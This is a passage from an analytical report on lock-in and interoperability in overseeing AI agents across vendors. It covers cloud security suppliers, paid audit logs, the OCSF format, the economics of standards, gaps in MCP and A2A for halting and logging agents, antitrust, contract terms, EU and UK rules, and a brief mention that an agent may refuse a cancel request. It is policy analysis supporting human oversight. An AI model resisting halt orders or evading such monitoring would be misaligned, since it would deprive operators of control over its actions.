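Amazon also sells a competitor's product alongside its own. AWS's *We invited a direct competitor into Security Hub Extended. Here's why* explains that customers kept asking for Upwind, which overlaps with parts of Security Hub. Amazon bills customers for Upwind and presumably keeps a share. Amazon reports that one large customer has already replaced its cloud security supplier with Upwind through Security Hub Extended. Google's purchase of Wiz gives Amazon another reason to help companies like Upwind, because Amazon would rather its customers didn't depend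 on Google for security.

### A permissions tool that Microsoft bought and withdrew

CloudKnox was an independent company whose product compared the permissions each account had with those it used. If the insurer's paying agent could delete customer records on three clouds but never did, the product would suggest removing that permission. Microsoft bought CloudKnox in 2021 and released the product in 2022 as Entra Permissions Management, which continued to cover Amazon's and Google's clouds.

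On 1 April 2025 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the product. It gave little explanation, saying the decision would "align with Microsoft's Security investments and differentiate our core identity categories". Directions on Microsoft (2025) noted that Microsoft offered no direct replacement, and inferred that few customers had adopted the product. Microsoft later moved the final date from 1 October to 1 November to give customers more time (Dadzie, 2025, *Important change announcement*). Customers had seven months in all to move to another supplier.

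Microsoft had already added some of Permissions Management's functions to the paid plan of Defender for Cloud in May 2024, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Entra Permissions Management retirement*. This overlap and weak sales are enough to explain the withdrawal. Microsoft also worked with another company, Delinea, to help customers move, which it would hardly have done if it had mainly wanted to tie them to its own products. But customers who had chosen CloudKnox as an independent supplier still had to find a new one four years after Microsoft bought the company.

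### Paying for the evidence

A security tool can't analyse records that a customer doesn't have. In May 2023, hackers linked to China used a Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The State Department noticed in June because it had a log of each time someone opened an email, and the log showed an unusual pattern. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with premium auditing, which the State Department had bought.

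At 2023 list prices, the business subscription that included premium auditing cost $57 per user per month, against $36 for the next one down. An insurer with 1,000 employees would have paid $252,000 a year more. That overstates the price of the log itself, because the expensive subscription included many other features and cheaper add-ons existed. But a customer without the log could have suffered the same attack with little chance of noticing it, whichever security company it hired.

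A week after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft promised to include the detailed email logs in its standard auditing at no extra charge. It also began keeping standard logs for 180 days instead of 90. US federal agencies received the change by February 2024. A government review board later recommended that all cloud providers include basic security logs in the normal price.

Microsoft's quick change suggests that it had not charged for the logs mainly to cover the cost of collecting them. It had more likely used them to sell a more expensive subscription, much as application vendors use single sign-on. Microsoft dropped the charge after an attack on senior officials and discussions with CISA, not because of competition. A failure that exposed one cyclist's medical details would probably not have the same effect.

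### A shared format for security findings

Customers who have the logs still face a different format from each cloud. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a shared set of event types and field names. In OCSF, failed logins on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds both become "Authentication" events with the same fields for the user, time and result. An analyst can then search for repeated failures across both clouds with a single query.

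Amazon, Splunk and 16 other companies launched OCSF in August 2022. Most of the founders, including CrowdStrike, Okta, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, sell security products. The project joined the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software, in November 2024. Microsoft and Google were not among the founders, and their main products for analysing security logs have their own formats.

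Amazon gains from OCSF because the format makes outside products easier to connect. All the partner products Amazon resells send their findings to Security Hub in OCSF, according to AWS's *Security Hub Extended expands to 21 curated partner solutions across 9 categories* (2026). This mostly brings data into Amazon's console. But Amazon also sells a service that keeps security logs as OCSF files in the customer's own storage, where a competitor's product can read them. This makes the customer's log history somewhat portable.

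The format doesn't cover what staff set up in a security product, such as lists of accepted risks and automatic responses to alerts. As with OpenTelemetry, a company that leaves Security Hub can take its events but has to rebuild these.

### Independents first, then the platforms

Independent companies were the first to check settings across rival clouds, and the platforms later copied and bought such tools. When Wiz was about a year old, Microsoft already had a competing product that covered its two main rivals and included free basic checks, so nearly all of Wiz's growth came after that. An independent supplier of agent controls with a good enough product and the access it needs might therefore succeed even though Microsoft sells Agent 365.

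Most buyers of independent AI security companies have been larger security companies, which bought Protect AI and Pangea, though a platform vendor bought Promptfoo. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and Check Point bought Lakera.

MediaLaws warns that the Wiz deal may draw investors towards startups that fill gaps in the big clouds' products rather than ones that could challenge them. The deal could also have the opposite effect, because Google paid $32 billion for a company whose main attraction was that it worked with every cloud, which gives investors a strong reason to fund another.

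### Settings that wait and actions that don't

Cloud security is a more favourable case than agent oversight because it mostly involves reading settings. If someone opens a database to the internet by mistake and nobody checks, it might stay open for 30 days. A daily scan would find it after 12 hours on average, cutting the delay by over 98%. But a daily scan of the insurer's payments would find the second windscreen payment only after the money had gone.

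Some cloud security tools can act faster. Upwind installs a sensor in the operating system of a customer's servers, where it watches programs as they run. It can do this because customers control the software on many of the servers they rent. The insurer has no such control over an agent that runs on a business platform's own servers, so a check there can hold a payment only if the vendor provides a way.

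Blocking also requires more dangerous permissions than reading does. The attacker who used Qubole's access could read data and collect secrets. If a supplier could halt the insurer's agents, an attacker who took over that supplier could stop every claim payment at once. Platform vendors therefore have a better safety reason to restrict permission to block than permission to read.

The European Commission's reasoning about Wiz may not apply to a supplier of agent controls either. The Commission relied on there being credible competitors and on other security companies being able to obtain the same data. Where a platform vendor such as SAP decides which outside agents may use its interfaces, a supplier may have to negotiate access that its competitors don't have. If a platform vendor bought the only supplier with such access to every major platform, customers who distrusted the new owner would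 have no comparable alternative.

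## Whether buyers, standards and regulation can change vendors' incentives

Customers, standards bodies and governments can all press vendors to open their platforms. Farrell and Simcoe describe four routes by which rival products become compatible:

- In a standards contest, each vendor promotes its own format and customers' choices decide which one wins.
- In a standards body, vendors negotiate a common format.
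- A powerful party, such as a government, a large customer or a dominant vendor, imposes a format.
- Connectors translate between formats that stay different.

Which route can work depends on why the products are incompatible in the first place.

### Why rivals fight over a standard they all want

Suppose the vendors of A and C would both gain from a common format for orders to halt an agent, because customers would then trust agents with more work. Each vendor already has its own format and wants the other to adopt it. Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, set out the payoffs in a game very similar to Farrell and Simcoe's. A vendor gains *b* if it uses its own format and *c* if both vendors use the same one. The table uses invented values of *b* = 2 and *c* = 5, in millions of dollars.

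| | C's vendor uses A's format | C's vendor uses C's format |
|---|---|---|
| A's vendor uses A's format | A's vendor gets *b* + *c* = 7, C's gets *c* = 5 | Each gets *b* = 2 |
| A's vendor uses C's format | Each gets 0 | A's vendor gets *c* = 5, C's gets *b* + *c* = 7 |

Both vendors do better with either common format than with separate ones. But the vendor whose format wins gets $2 million more than the other, so each has reason to hold out for its own. If they can't agree and each has to guess what the other will do, each sticks to its own format with probability (*b* + *c*)/2*c*, which is 70% here. The formats then match 42% of the time, and each vendor expects $3.5 million, which is less than even the vendor whose format loses would get from a standard. If *b* were $4 million, the formats would match 18% of the time.

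The private gain *b* can come from patents, a head start in building products, or customers who already use the format. Farrell and Simcoe add that firms prefer to standardise the parts that complement their own technology and keep control of the parts where they have an advantage. Agent vendors have similarly shared protocols that connect agents while keeping their control planes proprietary.

A vendor that would lose more from compatibility, through departing customers, than it gained would avoid any common format, even one based on its own technology. According to Simcoe and Watson, a sign of this is that a firm changes its technology whenever a rival tries to become compatible with it. Such a dispute ends only when the payoffs change, for example because a court or a major customer insists on compatibility. Standards bodies can therefore help vendors that want a common format but can't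 agree on one, while a vendor that gains from lock-in needs pressure from its customers or the law.

### Contests and committees

A standards contest can be quick, because vendors race to sign up early customers. But some customers end up with the losing product, and others delay buying until they know the winner. Farrell and Simcoe cite evidence that this happened in a 1990s contest over modem formats. Committees reach agreement more often but take longer.

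Committees also write many standards. Farrell and Simcoe describe a count of 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop. Individual companies had written 20% of them, and consortia and accredited standards bodies had written the rest. But agreement gets slower as more money depends on it. Delays at the body that sets internet standards grew as the internet became commercial. Agent vendors may therefore find it easier to agree now than later, when each has thousands of customers with rules written in that vendor's format.

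The two main agent protocols each began with one vendor and then moved to a foundation. Anthropic released MCP in 2024 and handed it over after rivals had adopted it. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025. A vendor that gives a format away can reassure others that it won't charge them for access later. Xerox did this with the Ethernet networking standard.

### What the agent protocols leave out

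MCP and A2A let agents do work, and neither was designed for supervising them.

| Function | MCP | A2A | What oversight still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists the tools a server offers | Describes an agent on an "agent card" | A complete list of a company's agents |
| Identity and permissions | Can control access to a server | The card says how callers must log in | An identity that carries an agent's limits between platforms |
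| Telemetry | Results of tool calls | Status of each task | A record of every step and approval |
| Policy enforcement | Can label a tool as destructive, but only as a hint | No common format for rules | Rules that any platform can apply |
| Stopping | Can cancel a request | Can ask to cancel a task, which the agent may refuse | An order to suspend an agent, with confirmation |

OpenTelemetry covers more of the telemetry, though its AI conventions are unfinished. Besides orders from a control plane, Forrester identifies two kinds of message for which platforms have no common format: warnings to the control plane that an agent has strayed outside its expected behaviour, and declarations of what a new agent can do, made before it starts work. Forrester wrote in early 2026 that connecting the existing standards was "nobody's job yet".

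When NIST launched its AI agent initiative, it warned that a fragmented market could hold back adoption. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes NIST's plan to help industry write standards, support open-source protocols and research agents' security and identity. In October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued a NIST blog series on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act, but this work is far from a format that a platform could adopt.

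The same month, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices, including monitoring agents, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and coordinating with those affected. They are meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, although they may also apply to companies that deploy them. The practices concern agents that break the limits their operator set, so they probably wouldn't cover the double windscreen payment, in which each of the insurer's agents did only what it was allowed to do.

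NIST can't order private vendors to adopt a standard, but the US government is a large customer, and its purchasing policy already encourages agencies to use standards that industry bodies have agreed on. If agencies bought only agents that accepted a common halt order, vendors would have a reason to support one. In a model by Farrell and Simcoe, having a neutral party break a committee's deadlock often produces a better outcome than letting the committee keep arguing, even if that party knows little about the technology.

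### Antitrust limits on cooperation

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competing vendors, including agreements on common controls. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. They claim that a slower pace would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, Fortune, 2026). The suit relies largely on public statements from 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other companies agreed.

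Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies needn't wait for one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

Agreeing on a common log format is much safer, because it doesn't hold back anyone's product and can make switching easier for customers. The risk would rise if vendors also agreed on what to charge outside monitors, or refused to connect with suppliers that lacked a certificate the vendors controlled.

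For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about slowing or coordinating the release of new AI capabilities. Most of those who answered opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI safety cooperation but saw value in official guidance. One thought a standards organisation might deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. These answers apply only loosely to log formats, because the Chamber's question was about releasing capabilities.

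An antitrust exemption looks unlikely anyway. Some senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the FTC's chair doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and the administration dismissed their request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

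Vendors of agent platforms can probably manage without an antitrust exemption. A 2004 US law already gives standards organisations some antitrust protection, though it doesn't cover the companies that take part in them. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. US agencies are also updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The agencies could state plainly in the new guidelines that common formats for logs and halt orders are acceptable.

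### Terms to put in the contract

A customer doesn't have to wait for a standard. Before signing, the insurer could ask C's vendor for these terms:

- Log export: every step an agent takes, with the links between steps, in a published format and within a minute. The export covers new features from the day they launch.
- Outside checks: the platform holds each payment until a control of the insurer's choice approves it. If no answer comes, the payment waits. (In Microsoft's preview for Copilot Studio, the agent went ahead after one second.)
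- Halts: the platform accepts a halt order from that control and confirms within ten seconds that the agent has stopped.
- Price: the vendor fixes its access charges for the whole contract and doesn't charge an outside control more than its own console for the same call.
- Exit: the export keeps running until the insurer has finished moving.

Future quality is hard to write into a contract, but precise terms help. The insurer can test whether the vendor meets them by submitting a fake duplicate claim every three months and checking that the payment is held. It could also withhold part of the fee if the test fails. But no contract can foresee every change to a product, so the insurer would need to update the terms at each renewal, when it may already be locked in to the vendor.

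A small insurer may not have the bargaining power to get any of this, but customers can act together. The US cable companies that depended on two suppliers of set-top boxes did better with modems, for which their joint research body, CableLabs, developed a common standard called DOCSIS. Insurers could similarly write shared contract terms, though each company would have to be free to decide whether to use them.

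Large customers can also set a standard alone, as Walmart helped to do for radio tags on goods. Farrell and Simcoe argue that these customers' interests often roughly match those of ordinary users, but they may not match those of outsiders. For example, an insurer will bargain harder over faults that cost it money than over the disclosure of a cyclist's medical details.

### A layer that the buyer owns

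The insurer could also put its own software between its agents and the tools they use. It would then own the rules and the log, and could keep both when it changed a supplier. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, tested a layer of this kind that they had built. It handles each request in four steps:

1. It removes any information that the tool isn't supposed to receive.
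2. It checks whether the company's rules allow the action.
3. It rules out suppliers that fail fixed conditions, such as where they keep data.
4. It chooses one of the remaining suppliers, sends the request and records the result.

A supplier here is whoever provides the tool, such as a payment service. In the main experiment, Waghmare and Sufi ran 2,400 scripted episodes, covering 12 kinds of situation with 50 variations of each and four ways of responding to each variation. The suppliers were synthetic and the experiment used no AI model.

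The most relevant cases are those where a supplier carries out an action but returns no usable reply. A program that simply tried the next supplier repeated the action every time. The layer treated the result as unknown and stopped, so it never caused two suppliers to carry out the same request. The drawback is that it also stopped when a request had timed out before anything happened. A simpler program built from standard parts performed just as well, so a company wouldn't need this particular product.

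The layer would not stop the second windscreen payment by default. It identifies repeated requests by the key attached to each one, and two claim numbers would presumably produce two keys. The insurer would have to build the key from the policy number and the date of the damage, so that the layer could return the first result instead of paying again.

As with MuleSoft's gateway, an agent with its own login to the payment service can bypass the layer. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the insurer may need the vendor's help to prevent this.

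Waghmare and Sufi hypothesize that owning such a layer lowers switching costs, but their study doesn't show whether it does in practice. They didn't measure the work of connecting a new supplier, and they didn't test replacing an agent's model or the platform it runs on. A company that builds a layer also has to maintain it, which may cost more than the lock-in it avoids.

### Number portability

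Some of the best evidence on what happens when a regulator forces suppliers to make something portable comes from telephone numbers. Before May 1993, a US company that changed its phone carrier had to give up its toll-free number, because the three digits after 800 identified the carrier. A shared database then allowed calls to be sent to any carrier, so companies could keep their numbers when they switched. Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, found that AT&T and MCI cut their toll-free prices in response.

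They did so even though the market was growing rapidly, so growth had not removed the effect of lock-in on prices. This makes it less likely that rapid growth alone will protect customers of agent platforms.

Mobile carriers resisted number portability for years. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered it in 1996 with a deadline of June 1999, then postponed the deadline to November 2002 and again to November 2003 after industry requests. Verizon Wireless and the industry's trade association challenged the rule in court and lost in June 2003. The carriers objected to the cost and argued that the market was already competitive. Their resistance fits the view that suppliers fight to keep switching costs high, but it doesn't show how much of their motive was to lock in customers.

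An agent's identity belongs to the directory that issued it, much as old toll-free numbers belonged to the phone company that issued them. A shared register could let an agent keep its identity when its owner changed directories, but every system that trusted the agent would have to consult the register.

### What EU and UK rules require

Three EU laws affect how customers can supervise agents or leave a platform.

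| Law | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data Act | Cloud services must let customers take their data and switch, normally within 30 days after at most two months' notice | In application since September 2025; most switching charges end on 12 January 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk systems must record events automatically and let a person stop them; providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Not yet in application |
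| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms need exit plans and audit rights for technology suppliers that support critical or important functions | In application since January 2025 |

None of them expressly requires a platform to let a rival's control plane block or halt its agents.

The Data Act comes closest to requiring portable controls. It covers data that a customer's use of a service generates, apart from the provider's trade secrets, so it probably covers most of an agent's activity log. Its preamble also counts security settings and access rights among the digital assets that customers should be able to move. An insurer in the EU could therefore ask for a copy of its rules, but the vendor doesn't have to translate them into a form that a competitor's product can run. Where no common standard exists, the vendor can usually supply the data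 in a widely used machine-readable format.

The Act also sets interoperability duties for services that a customer uses side by side. These should help the insurer read records from A, B and C together, but they do not require vendors to obey an outside halt order.

The AI Act's logging duties probably wouldn't cover the insurer's claims agents. The Act's list of high-risk insurance uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not paying windscreen claims. For the listed uses, an amendment this year postponed the duties until December 2027. The duties apply to each system separately, so they don't require logs that can be linked across vendors.

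DORA may do more in practice because it works through contracts. If an agent platform supports an important function, the contract must give the insurer the right to inspect and audit the vendor, and a transition period when the insurer leaves. Every contract must also require the vendor to return data in an accessible format when the contract ends. A small insurer couldn't negotiate these terms alone, but a vendor that refuses them risks losing financial customers throughout the EU. The audit rights may matter more than the exit terms, since independent audits reduced harm more than lower switching costs did in Burnat and Davidson's model.

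An exit plan doesn't guarantee that a firm can leave its provider. Waghmare and Sufi cite a European Central Bank finding that at the end of 2023, before DORA applied, 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced externally were difficult or impossible to move to another provider.

Competition authorities are examining the cloud platforms. In July 2025 the UK's CMA found that fees for moving data and technical barriers were harming competition in cloud services, and recommended investigating whether to give Amazon and Microsoft strategic market status in that market. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether the two companies' clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. Gatekeepers must give business users free, continuous and real-time access to the data those users generate on the service, which is close to the telemetry access an outside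 monitor needs. The CMA's separate proposal on Microsoft's business software is more directly relevant to controls because it includes Entra ID.

### Objections to compulsory access

Farrell and Klemperer favour "thoughtfully pro-compatibility public policy". There are several ways to do it badly.

A government might choose a standard too early. Farrell and Simcoe warn that officials may lack technical expertise, give in to the companies they regulate, or lock a market into the format they support. Agents' log formats are still changing, so a law that fixed one today could soon be out of date. A law could instead require vendors to let customers export every step with its links, without specifying the format, since software can translate between formats.

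Forced access could also weaken security. An outside console that can halt agents is a target for attackers, and a badly written connector can cause failures without any attack. Farrell and Simcoe note that device drivers, often written by outside hardware makers, were widely believed to be the most common cause of computer system failures. Under the Data Act, providers don't have to compromise the security of their service. That exception is necessary, though a vendor could invoke it to refuse harmless requests.

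Regulators could limit the danger by setting separate rules for reading logs, holding individual payments and stopping agents. A vendor could require security tests and short-lived credentials for the riskier powers, as long as it applied the same conditions to its own products that pose the same risk.

Complying costs small vendors more per customer. If an export system costs $2 million a year to run, a vendor with 1,000 customers pays $2,000 per customer, while one with 50 pays $40,000. The rules for gatekeepers and for companies with strategic market status avoid this problem by covering only very large firms. The FCC also gave mobile carriers outside the 100 largest metropolitan areas six more months to introduce portability.

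Exempting small vendors from every requirement would leave gaps in the insurer's joined log. Every vendor may therefore need to offer a basic log export, while the duty to accept outside checks and halts could apply first to the largest vendors. Shared open-source code would reduce the cost of the export. Small vendors would also benefit because customers could switch to them more easily from the large platforms.
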